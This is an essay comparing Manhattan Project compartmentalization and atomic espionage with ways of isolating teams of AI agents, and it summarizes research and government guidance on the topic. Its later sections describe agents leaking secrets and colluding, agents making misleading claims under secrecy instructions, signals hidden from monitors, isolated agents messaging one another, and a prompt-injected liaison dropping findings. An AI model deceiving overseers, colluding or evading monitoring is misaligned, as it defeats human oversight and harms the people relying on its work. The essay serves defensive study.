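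David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, saw much less. He made molds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeezed the plutonium evenly. Compartmentalization had kept him from knowing that he was working on an atomic bomb. According to the Joint Committee, he found out when Soviet agents told his wife and she told him. His case shows that keeping an employee ignorant offers little protection once an outsider knows enough to explain the job to him.

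Greenglass then learned far more than his duties required and drew a rough sketch of the bomb with 12 pages of notes. But his lack of training seems to have limited what he could pass on more than the compartment around his workshop did. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula about the lenses, he could not supply it. When Gold suggested visiting him again on a trip to see Fuchs, Gold's Soviet superior thought it wasn't worth the trouble. After the war the Soviets offered to pay for Greenglass to study at the University of Chicago so he could return to atomic research, but the university rejected him.

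Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer as a spy until 2019. He was an engineer in the Army unit that supplied technicians to Los Alamos, and he worked on the electrical system for detonating the explosives around the plutonium. He saw less of the project than Fuchs did, but his work covered practical details that a theoretical physicist might not know. How much he passed on is still unclear.

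George Koval was also in the Army, but he had trained with Soviet military intelligence before the war. He was born in Iowa, and his family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932. At Oak Ridge he worked in health physics, which is the protection of people from radiation. Health physics staff have to take measurements wherever people handle dangerous material, so they have reason to enter many workplaces. He later moved to Dayton, Ohio, where he learned about the polonium device that helped start the chain reaction in an implosion bomb. In 2007, Russia posthumously gave him its highest civilian honor.

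Koval's job illustrates a problem in designing compartments. The safety scare at Oak Ridge in 1944 showed how dangerous it was to keep out people who could look at the whole plant and understand what they saw. But letting such people in creates links between compartments, and Koval was in a position to exploit one.

There were probably other spies. OSTI lists several sources known only by code name, including a physicist who moved to Hanford in 1943. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret papers at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet officers never found out who he was. Conclusions about which jobs let people spy are therefore based on the spies investigators or historians have identified.

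### Separate couriers, shared cables

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time, and OSTI notes that none of them knew the other two were spying. All three held communist beliefs, and during the war they could think of the Soviet Union as an ally. Their decisions to spy were therefore linked without any coordination, and separating them could not remove that link. It was much weaker than in the example where everyone leaks or nobody does, however, because most communists in wartime jobs did not become spies.

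The Soviets kept their agents apart for security, but Gold collected information from both Fuchs and Greenglass, once on the same trip. Because he knew both men, his confession after his arrest in May 1950 led the FBI to Greenglass. Greenglass then named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who had recruited him. The US government executed Rosenberg and his wife Ethel in 1953.

Wellerstein points out that Hall had used a different courier, Lona Cohen, so Gold had nothing to tell the FBI about him. The FBI learned about Hall from Venona and questioned him, but he admitted nothing. The government was unwilling to reveal Venona in court, and it never charged him.

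Having a separate courier protected Hall from Gold's confession, but Hall also had to keep quiet. Fuchs was in a similar position in late 1949, when MI5 had the cables but little it could show a jury. If he had kept denying everything, he might have escaped prison too, and Gold and Greenglass might have stayed free longer.

Soviet compartments also shared a weakness, because cables about agents who had never met and used different couriers were encrypted with the same cipher system. When clerks reused sheets from the one-time pads, they put many of these agents at risk together. American investigators could then read about people whom years of searches and censorship at the sites had failed to expose.

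But Venona gave only a partial view. In August 1950, codebreakers at the Armed Forces Security Agency wrote that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the wartime atomic spy ring (AFSA, 1950). Hall was still free, and nobody had publicly connected Koval or Seborer with espionage.

### What Soviet scientists did with the secrets

The Soviets also compartmentalized the stolen material. Igor Kurchatov, who directed their bomb project, read the reports and could share them with very few colleagues. He could steer other scientists toward a promising method without telling them how he knew of it. This protected the spies much as sanitized reports protected Ultra.

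In replies to readers of his article, Wellerstein writes that Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the spies' reports and redid all of the work independently. They had good reason, since an enemy could have planted errors that would take years to discover. Having several spies helped, because if Hall and Fuchs described implosion in the same way without knowing about each other, both reports were more believable.

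The first Soviet bomb, which the Soviets tested on 29 August 1949, was almost identical in design to the one that Americans had tested in New Mexico. But estimates of how much time the spies had saved vary widely:

| Who made the estimate | Whose spying it covers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer and Groves | Fuchs alone | About a year |
| Joint Committee | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May | At least 18 months |
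| William Laurence, *New York Times* science writer | Fuchs alone | 3 to 10 years |
| OSTI | All Soviet spies in the project | At least 12 to 18 months |

The estimates differ partly because they count different spies. They also depend on how people converted information into time saved. The Joint Committee judged that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along. This estimate leaves out the time the Soviets spent checking the information, and it assumes they could use it as quickly as the Americans could have.

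A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, and producing that material was most of the work. Wellerstein notes that spies supplied some information on production, but the Soviets had to work out most of it themselves. Benedict believed that what Fuchs knew about gaseous diffusion could have saved them years of development. He may have been right about that process, but it enriches uranium and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the time saved could not have brought the 1949 test forward by nearly as much.

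Wellerstein thinks it is very hard to measure how much time the Soviets saved. One or two years seems more plausible than Laurence's upper figure of ten, since capable Soviet scientists were already working on the problem and knew after Hiroshima that a bomb could work. Even a year was a serious loss by Groves's standard, because he saw secrecy as a way to make a rival spend more time and money and did not expect it to keep the bomb from other countries forever.

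### Spies in signals intelligence

John Cairncross, a British civil servant, probably gave the Soviets their first news of the bomb in September 1941, though OSTI notes that he later denied it. He was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister who saw some of the British discussions about whether a bomb was feasible. Around the same time, a Columbia physicist's remark about a hugely powerful explosive reached the Soviet office in New York through a doctor. According to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, the officers there had no idea what it meant, but they sent it to Moscow. Like Bletchley, Moscow could combine reports that made little sense separately. Cairncross confirmed to Moscow that Harold Urey was coming to see British atomic scientists, and a few months later Moscow told New York to make the bomb a leading priority.

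In 1942 Cairncross moved to Bletchley, where he worked on German messages in Hut 3 and gave the deciphered texts to the Soviets. Britain was already sending Moscow some of this intelligence with its source disguised, but the deciphered texts showed that it came from broken ciphers. Hut 3's staff had to read messages from many German units to interpret them, so any member of the staff would be valuable to a spy service. By changing jobs, Cairncross had also carried knowledge from one secret field into another.

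William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist at the US Army's codebreaking center, had also worked for Soviet intelligence. Colleagues asked him for help with Russian, which gave him a reason to see what several teams were doing. Gardner recalled that Weisband had watched him work out a list of atomic scientists from a Soviet cable. In 1948 the Soviets changed many of the ciphers that Americans had been reading, and American officials came to blame Weisband. They never charged him with espionage, though he served a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury.

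The new ciphers came too late to protect Fuchs, because the Americans already had copies of the wartime cables and the codebreakers kept reading them.

### Broad networks and technical jobs

More recent leakers have often been junior employees who had access through computer networks or technical work. They released the material to the public or to an online group, while Fuchs secretly passed his to a foreign government.

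In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst stationed near Baghdad, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. The cables were on a Secret-level network that people across the government could use, partly because agencies had widened sharing after 2001. Manning had no obvious need for reports from embassies around the world, but her clearance and network access were enough to reach them.

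With so many users, even very reliable people are a risk. Suppose half a million people can read a set of files and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one person leaks it is 1 − 0.999999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 39%. Each person is ten thousand times less likely to leak than those in the first example, but there are five thousand times as many people.

Edward Snowden worked for contractors at the NSA, including as a systems administrator in Hawaii. To keep computers running, administrators may need access to files they have no reason to read. In 2013, Snowden gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. One revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize this. Snowden's access let him find a program that the courts had not yet examined in an open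 case, but it also let him take far more than he needed to expose that program.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, helped maintain computer systems for an intelligence unit. He had a Top Secret clearance and could read reports on the war in Ukraine and other subjects far outside his work. He shared many of them with an online chat group. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. Air Force investigators found that people in his unit had seen him reading intelligence he did not need for his job, and that some had failed to report everything they knew.

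## How AI agents differ from cleared staff

The government investigated Jack Teixeira's past before giving him a clearance, and he faced prison if he leaked. Neither safeguard works the same way on an AI agent, which is usually a language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more) combined with software that lets it use tools. An agent has no private past to investigate, and nobody can send it to prison. But a firm can erase what its agents have stored and record every message they send, which no employer could do with people. These differences make compartments more effective in some ways and less effective in others.

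### Secrets and joint action

Groves compartmentalized the Manhattan Project mainly to keep knowledge from an enemy, and a single leak to Germany could have been a disaster. The main reason to isolate AI agents is to stop them from acting together, and they would need more than one leak to do that. They would have to find others with the same aim, agree on what to do and divide the work, and a barrier could stop them at any of these steps.

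AI agents might not need to communicate much to coordinate. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how much information agents exchange need not limit the harm they can do together, because agents with enough shared understanding can settle on a harmful action with a very small signal.

Most experiments on AI agents and restricted information test whether agents leak it, not whether they work together. These experiments help show whether a barrier between agents keeps information from passing, but an agent can leak a secret without sharing any aim with the recipient.

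### Copies of one model

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass spied independently at Los Alamos, partly because they held similar political beliefs. Copies of one model have much more in common because they come from the same training. If a flaw in that training has a 1% chance of giving every copy the same harmful aim, dividing the copies into ten compartments does not reduce that chance.

Models also make matching choices without exchanging messages. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions with no right answer, which earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One asked players to choose among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. The score was the chance that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choices score about 1.

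When people and models were told only to pick an answer to the Nottingham questions, people scored 1.20 for matching one another, a group of three large Llama models scored 2.21, and a pair of Qwen models scored 1.99. On a question with five options, this means two people would match 24% of the time and two answers from the Llama group would match 44% of the time. People did much better when told to match a partner, and on the Nottingham questions they then did about as well as the models or better.

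Picking the same year is much simpler than devising the same plan. The matches could also be fragile. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often chose the first option in a shuffled list, which produces a match only if both players see the same order. Copies with different instructions and different work might diverge quickly. Still, separated copies are clearly not independent, and ten compartments were so much safer than one because they were independent.

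Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family matched more often than those in a mixed group, so an organization could reduce this agreement by using models from several developers. One advantage of similarity is that testing one copy of a model reveals a good deal about the others, whereas the Army learned nothing about Hall from vetting Fuchs.

### Loyalty, punishment and instructions

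People keep secrets partly out of loyalty and partly because they fear punishment. AI agents mostly have instructions instead. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests how well such instructions work by simulating a company in which four employees leave their agents to assign people to two tasks. Two of them, Alice and Carol, have privately told colleagues that they want to avoid a third, Bob, because he has harassed them. Either Alice or Carol has to work with him, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. An agent therefore cannot be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the task without Bob all at once.

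The researchers ran seven open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, ten times each under three sets of instructions. Each run had one agent for Alice and one for Carol, so there were 140 such agents at each level:

| Instruction about private information | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 59% |
| General | 29% | 76% |
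| Strong and specific | 1% | 69% |

The strong instruction protected its intended secret about as well as anyone could hope, but it was less effective for another private fact, that Alice and Carol were unprepared for the task they were asking for. Agents disclosed this fact in 25% of cases without any instruction and in 16% with the strong one. The instruction was mainly about colleagues' private messages, so its wording probably didn't fully cover this fact.

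Agents under the general instruction usually first worked out correctly what to keep private, but then revealed it under routine pressure, such as an approaching deadline, a proposed coin flip or a direct yes-or-no question. Before posting, they tended to check whether a message named Bob, but not whether a reader could guess that it was about him.

Secrecy also came with more deception. Most of the agents that misled others gave a true but secondary reason to hide the real one, and some made claims that their own information contradicted. Telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf made almost no difference. An overseer who relies on agents' explanations could therefore be worse off after telling them to keep secrets. Only 16 of the 70 runs under the general instruction ended with both tasks properly staffed.

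These results all come from one invented scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply elsewhere. They also tested two closed models. Claude Opus 5 rarely disclosed the secret but often misled, while GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed it more often and misled less.

Other tests also found large differences between models. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), agents bargained for a user, and the other side sometimes used a pretext to ask for a private fact or the user's bargaining limit. Agents revealed this information in 2% to 56% of these attempts, depending on the model.

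Classification markings tell cleared staff how to handle a document, but they seem to help agents less. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) includes 44 cases in which the sensitive text carries a label such as "CONFIDENTIAL" and a prohibition. Only three of ten agents leaked less on these cases than on the others when asked follow-up questions. The marked cases may have been harder in other ways, so this doesn't show that labels are useless, but an organization could not rely on them alone.

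*Trilemma* also gives some evidence of how agents act when they know they share an aim. In some runs, Alice and Carol had told each other that they wanted to avoid Bob. In 105 runs, Alice's agent read that conversation and then wrote to Carol's agent. In 74 of them it made some gesture of support, such as declining to push Carol toward Bob. In 26 it made no such gesture and urged Carol's agent to accept the task with Bob. Knowing about a shared aim did not reliably make the agents allies, though in this case only one of the two employees could get what she wanted.

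### How the pattern of connections affects leaks

Groves controlled who could talk to whom as well as who could read what. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested how much such connections matter for AI agents. They ran 485 business, financial, medical and legal scenarios, each with two agents and with larger groups. Every scenario included a protected fact that only certain agents were entitled to receive, and none of the agents added to make the larger groups were entitled to it.

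These are the results for Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, when nobody was trying to extract anything:

| Arrangement | Scenarios in which the fact reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0%, because there was no added agent |
| One coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents, all connected | 45.6% |
| Seven agents, all connected | 44.1% |
| Ten agents, all connected | 44.7% |
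| Seven agents in a two-level hierarchy | 49.9% |

The share of scenarios with an unauthorized disclosure of any kind stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, even when some runs included an attacker. Connections between agents mainly affected where the fact went rather than whether it got out. The number of agents mattered little, since ten connected agents did no worse than four.

The hierarchy, the arrangement most like an ordinary organization, did worst here, but with the other three models the rates varied little between arrangements. The choice of model mattered more. Across the larger groups, the fact reached an added agent in 9% to 12% of scenarios with Gemini-3.7-Flash and in 57% to 66% with GPT-5-mini.

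The software connecting the agents also made a large difference. Ogundoyin and Ikram measured how often a disclosed fact reached an added agent in the hierarchy. With AutoGen, in which agents send each other messages, the fact reached the added agent in 34.0% of cases when that agent was directly connected to the one that disclosed it, but in only 2.8% when the fact had to pass through others. With LangGraph, in which agents share a common store of information, the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%.

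The two researchers think the shared store may explain this, though other differences between the programs could contribute. If they are right, the store connects the agents the way a shared filing room would connect two compartments. Putting agents further apart on an organization chart then achieves little while they can all read the same files.

The researchers also built a filter that checks which agent is about to receive a protected fact and disguises the fact if that agent isn't entitled to it, much as Allied officers rewrote Ultra for lower headquarters. The filter reduced the share of protected facts that unauthorized recipients could read from 96.7% to 29.25%. It let through 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% for a system that blacked out everything sensitive it detected. Nearly all the remaining leaks were facts the filter had not recognized as sensitive, a judgment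 that a human censor would also have had to make.

### Harmless pieces and broad knowledge

Checking each disclosure separately misses secrets that can be worked out only by combining disclosures. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. A manager gives one agent a random digit, say 5, and gives another the last digit of 5 + 7, which is 2. Neither digit alone reveals anything about the secret, but anyone who has both can subtract 5 from 2 and add 10, because the result is negative, to recover the 7.

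*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets a limit, I(O; S) ≤ ε, on how much each agent in a chain can reveal about its own secret S through its output O. Even if every agent stays within its limit, the chain as a whole can reveal much more, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones pass on.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether an agent could piece together private information by questioning other agents that each held a harmless table. In one of the 119 scenarios, one table matched customer numbers to names and another matched customer numbers to purchases. Together they could reveal that a named customer was monitoring his own heart. When the agents holding the tables did no more than reason step by step before answering, two of the three models tested blocked only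 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions.

The defending agents blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive questions when they also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn. But this made them too cautious, and the success rate for legitimate requests fell from 64%–76% to 53%–62%. The best compromise was to let the agents share a record of the questions and answers so far and refuse if any of them objected. This blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions, and 66% to 70% of legitimate requests still succeeded.

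Under the compromise, the agents could notice that someone was collecting pieces only by seeing what their colleagues had given away, so the shared record brought together the pieces that the separate tables kept apart.

Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an agent would achieve unaided. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same problem in ordinary work and did not find it. They ran 179,098 checks, most of them on pairs of agents, for protected facts that someone could work out from messages that did not state them. An automated judge flagged 550 possible cases, but manual review confirmed none of them. Many of the protected facts were details such as account numbers, which people can seldom infer from other information. Combining facts seems to be a serious risk when the facts fit together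 closely and someone is trying to assemble them, and a much smaller risk otherwise.

Facts about uranium enrichment were closely connected, and Karl Cohen thought an expert like Fuchs could infer far more from a few numbers than a clerk could. Groves could give routine jobs to people without the training to draw such conclusions, but a general-purpose model brings broad knowledge to every task, including routine ones. When Aharon and colleagues asked GPT-oss-120B which of five years was the most culturally relevant, it often chose 1978, when Nottingham Forest won the football league. Other models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

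An agent's training knowledge counts against compartments, because an agent in a clerk's job may infer what only an expert would have inferred at Oak Ridge. None of these experiments measured how much that knowledge helps agents work out what they haven't been told. It should help most with science and other widely documented subjects, but it can't supply a random password or a decision that a firm made last week.

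### What an agent can forget

Someone who leaves a compartment still remembers what was in it, as Fuchs did after he left Los Alamos. An agent's operator can delete its conversation and stored notes, then start a fresh copy without them. This is probably the clearest advantage agents have over people, although deletion does not remove what the model learned in training.

The advantage shrinks when agents keep long-term memories, as many now do because it makes them more useful. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) presents 288 invented case histories in which no single conversation reveals a secret but the whole series does. In one, a user mentions an appointment date, later gives a booking code, and later still comes across a directory showing that the code refers to a counseling program at a particular clinic.

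The researchers then gave an agent an ordinary task that did not require the secret and a short instruction not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret. With six different memory systems, the agent disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 22.9% when the agent could see every past conversation in full and zero when it could see none. All the answers came from one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and larger models might do better or worse.

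These results support erasing memory between tasks, but it is hard to know when to erase it. Yang and colleagues point out that each piece of information looks harmless when the agent stores it, and that deleting records after a disclosure does not undo what the recipient has learned. If the recipient is another agent, the operator has to know that it received the message and erase its memory too. Erasure also removes experience the agent could have used, which slows its work, though less than replacing engineers after every task would have slowed Groves.

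### Complete records and limited readers

Censors at Los Alamos read the mail, but they could not hear every conversation. An operator of AI agents can record every message the agents send one another and all their use of tools and shared files. These records are useful because agents may leak far more among themselves than in their final answers. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite an earlier benchmark, AgentLeak, in which checking only the final outputs missed 41.7% of violations.

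Someone still has to check the records, and the runs comparing different connections produced 122,220 pieces of evidence. Simple matching settled most of them, but 36,568 needed judgment, which another language model provided. In a test on 299 similar examples that people had labeled, that model caught 30 of the 32 leaks and raised three false alarms. This is a good result, but the sample was small and the agents in it were not trying to hide anything.

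A reader can also miss what is wrong with a message. The misleading explanations in *Trilemma* sounded plausible and professional. The models' written reasoning sometimes revealed the problem. Of the 41 agents that made false claims under the general instruction, 20 had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those then justified it. The other 21 had read the contradicting fact but never acknowledged it, so a monitor that searched for admissions would have missed them. The researchers could not see the full reasoning of the two closed models.

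MI5 intercepted Fuchs's letters and telephone calls, but they gave nothing away. AI agents could be even harder to monitor because of the volume of messages they produce. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that the work of oversight may outgrow people's ability to intervene, that messages between agents may drift into forms people cannot follow, and that agents may hide signals in ordinary text. An operator could then have a complete record of the agents' messages without realizing that they contained a plan.

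## Dividing an organization of AI agents

Reading agents' messages may not reveal a harmful plan, so some researchers have proposed organizing agents in ways that make such a plan hard to form. Security agencies now recommend several of the same measures, mainly to limit the damage an attacker can do.

### Bostrom and Drexler

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the goals of an institution made up of many digital workers depend on how the workers are organized as well as on their individual goals. A well-designed institution might therefore behave safely even if its members were not fully trustworthy, much as a bank does not rely on every cashier being honest. Conversely, agents that are harmless alone might do harm together, which is the fear behind an emergent collective aim.

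The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, took on a common belief that several highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude against people. He republished his argument as an essay in 2022, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adds comments from 2025. He listed conditions that help or hinder collusion:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
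|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| The plan still works if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | They differ, or their objectives conflict |
| Any two can communicate | Information moves through a few limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little |
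| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Compartments mainly limit communication channels and shared knowledge. The other conditions depend on choices such as which models an organization uses and whether it rewards some of them for finding faults in the others' work. Drexler thinks organizations would often make these choices anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics lead to better answers.

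Drexler was writing about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can answer a question without knowing what it was asked before or how its answers were used. AI agents work over many steps, see the results of their actions and often keep memories, so they usually fall on the side of the fifth row that makes collusion easier. He makes a good case that some arrangement of AI systems could prevent collusion, but an ordinary company's agents wouldn't necessarily be arranged that way.

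For large tasks, Drexler would have some AI systems compete to propose plans and let people choose among them with advice from other systems. Specialized agents would carry out the chosen plan in small steps while separate systems monitored the work and reported to people. He has warned against merging all these jobs into a single opaque process. He adds that giving a model a narrow job does not make its abilities narrow, so it may still know a great deal about the other agents' jobs.

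### Lessons from price-fixing

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from a different precedent, the methods governments use to stop companies from fixing prices. One method is to restrict what competitors can learn about each other. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were signaling future price increases through public announcements and had them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

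The three researchers propose similar limits for AI agents. An operator could show each agent a different, partly overlapping view of the situation. If an agent's partner then did something unexpected, the agent could not tell whether the partner had broken their agreement or had seen different information. The operator could also report other agents' actions late and only as totals, or keep changing the names under which agents meet so that they cannot form lasting partnerships.

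Groves's compartments were meant to keep people from learning a secret, but partitions between AI agents would work even on agents that had already agreed to collude. Like criminal gangs, these agents would need to catch cheats, and the partitions would make it harder for them to check that the others were keeping the agreement.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend bringing in new agents regularly, shuffling agents between groups and using models from different developers. They acknowledge that all these restrictions can hinder legitimate cooperation. Restrictions can also scatter the evidence an investigator would need, or keep an agent from reporting collusion it has noticed.

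Agents may be able to collude without exchanging messages, so blocking their messages may not prevent it. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, who simulated pricing programs that learned by trial and error in a market with few sellers. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices, although nobody had programmed them to collude and they did not communicate explicitly.

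### What five governments recommend

Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), a guide to AI agents. The NSA (2026), one of the six, announced its publication on 30 April 2026.

The agencies worry most about attackers who trick an agent or take over a tool it uses. In one scenario, a company lets an agent sort customer support requests and gives another firm's scheduling tool broad access without checking the tool carefully. An attacker takes over the tool and uses it to reach customer accounts. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can move on to agents that handle billing and refunds.

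To limit this kind of damage, the agencies recommend using separate agents for different functions and strictly controlling what passes between them. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, which works like a badge that is very hard to forge. The organization should refuse access to any agent missing from its register, which is similar to the access lists that compartments have long had.

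The agencies also want the system to check an agent's permission at every request. In the support scenario, the system checked the agent's permissions only at the start, and the agent kept relying on them. This resembles the gap in Bell and LaPadula's theorem, where someone loses access to a compartment but still has one of its files open.

The agencies want the agents kept apart, but they recommend recording all exchanges between them in a single log that no agent can alter. Idowu and colleagues' changing names would make this log harder to use unless the operator kept a private list of which name belonged to which agent.

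The agencies suggest having several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and having a person approve it as well when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents may be a weaker check than it appears if they are all copies of one model.

A few recommendations apply more directly to an aim that emerges among agents as a group. The agencies warn that interactions between agents can develop in risky ways, and they advise comparing agents' active objectives with an approved version before the agents act. This check would catch a change that an agent has written into its stated plan, but it could miss a shared aim that appears only in the agents' behavior.

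### Tested or only proposed

Researchers have tested some of these measures, but mostly against leaks or price-fixing:

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Filtering messages according to who will receive them | Experiments on leaks |
| Erasing memory between tasks | Experiments on leaks |
| Changing which agents are connected | Experiments on leaks, with results that varied by model and software |
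| Penalizing collusion | Simulations of pricing programs |
| Using more agents and more varied ones | A study of pricing by language models |
| Partial views, delayed reports and changing names | Proposed by Idowu and colleagues, who ran no experiments |
| Competing proposers and critics | Argued for by Drexler |
| Separate domains and controlled handoffs | Recommended by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who report no tests of them |

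The pricing results are encouraging. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, which Idowu and colleagues summarize, programs running competing platforms reliably learned to collude. When the researchers penalized platforms for charging more than the market average, collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. Keppo and colleagues found that language models colluded less on prices when there were more of them and their algorithms varied.

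Price-fixing is easier to study than most forms of collusion, because economists can calculate what a competitive price would be and measure how far the agents' prices depart from it. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for agents that write software or reports. Idowu and colleagues note that people often don't know how honest agents would behave in a new setting, which makes it hard to recognize collusion.

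The six agencies are just as cautious, saying current tests can give different results when the wording changes slightly and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate a design reliably. They advise organizations to check regularly whether their agents can get around safeguards, including barriers to communication. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

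### Forty agents and a drug-safety report

Suppose a drug company uses 40 agents to prepare a safety report on a medicine that is on the market. Ten analyze the clinical trials, ten go through side-effect reports from doctors and patients, ten review laboratory studies, and ten search published research and draft the text. This already goes beyond the advice of the six agencies, which would limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

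If all 40 agents can contact one another, 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs are in direct contact. If the company separates the four groups of 10, each group has 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, or 180 in all. One member of each group serves as its liaison, and the four liaisons can all contact one another, which adds 6 pairs for a total of 186. The other 594 pairs lose direct contact. A message between ordinary agents in different groups has to pass through two liaisons.

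To see what the company might gain, suppose a harmful plan needs five agents that can reach one another, and each agent has a 10% chance of being one that would join. These are the chances that at least five such agents are in contact:

| Arrangement | Each agent's 10% chance is independent | Either all would join or none would |
|---|---|---|
| 40 agents, all connected | 37% | 10% |
| Four groups of ten with no liaisons | 0.7% | 10% |

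If the agents are independent, separation reduces the risk by a factor of more than 50. With liaisons, the actual risk would be between 0.7% and 37%, depending on what they pass on. If the agents are copies that would all join or all refuse, separation makes no difference, because any group of ten already contains enough of them. The risk for real copies with different work and instructions probably falls between the two columns.

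The example also shows why Drexler's first two conditions belong together. A single group of ten independent agents has only a 0.2% chance of including five that would join, so going from ten connected agents to 40 makes it far more likely that the plan finds enough participants. But larger numbers protect an organization when a plan needs nearly everyone to join. Price-fixing often does, since one seller who undercuts the rest can ruin the agreement.

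### When two groups do the same work

A patient who took part in a trial may also appear in a doctor's side-effect report and in a published article. Three of the company's groups could each spend days working out which records describe the same person, without knowing that the others were doing it too.

The company could keep a list of tasks, without their results, that every group can read. This would be more limited than Oppenheimer's colloquium, but an agent about to match patient records would see that another group had already started.

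However, the list lets every agent see what all the others are working on, which is useful to an agent looking for partners. If agents can write freely on the list, they can also use it to communicate between groups. The company could have a human coordinator keep the list and show it to no one else, but the coordinator would then have to notice when two groups describe the same task in different words.

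Some duplicated work is worth keeping, as it was when the Manhattan District pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once. The drug company might want two groups to count cases of liver injury separately and compare their totals. It would pay for the count twice, and the comparison would catch fewer errors if both groups used the same model, because they would tend to make the same ones.

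Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system of Claude models in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that research it separately. When the lead agent gave only brief instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic reduced such overlaps by having the lead agent give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries for its task. It did not publish a rate of duplication, but it reported that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. Some of the extra work was useful, since the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. All these figures are the developer's own and come from models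 that are now more than a year old.

### When one group holds a hazard another needs

The laboratory group finds that a common antifungal medicine slows the body's breakdown of the company's drug, so patients who take both have too much of the drug in their blood. The trials excluded anyone taking the antifungal, so the trial group sees nothing wrong. The side-effect group has a dozen reports of liver injury but no reason to check what else those patients were taking.

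A system that releases information only on request will fail when agents don't know what to ask for, even if every agent has done its assigned work and followed the rules. The staff at Oak Ridge were in a similar position because they did not know to ask about water.

The group that holds the fact therefore has to be responsible for reporting it. The laboratory group could send every other group a short warning about the antifungal while keeping its files to itself, much as Allied officers passed on Ultra intelligence as ordinary orders. The other groups also need a way to ask questions, which the pilots on the Iran rescue mission lacked. The company could open a temporary line between one laboratory agent and one side-effect agent, which would add one pair to the 186.

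Any channel that reaches all the groups can carry more than the task requires. Idowu and colleagues suggest restricting messages to formats that hold only what the task requires. A form with a fixed list of hazards would leave an agent little room to pass on a plan, but the agent couldn't use it to report a hazard that nobody had foreseen. Adding a space for comments would let the agent report such a hazard, but would also give it room to pass on a plan.

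Too many warnings would also be a problem. If each of the 40 agents sent one a day to the 30 agents outside its group, the agents would do 1,200 readings a day between them and could overlook the warning about the antifungal. A human editor could read the 40 warnings and pass on the serious ones, though this would delay them. But the editor would need to know enough pharmacology to recognize the serious ones.

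### When a liaison goes wrong

The liaison for the side-effect group leaves the liver injuries out of its summary for the group that drafts the report. The liaison may have made a mistake, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in one of the reports it read. The drafting group never sees the original reports, so it writes that there were no serious findings.

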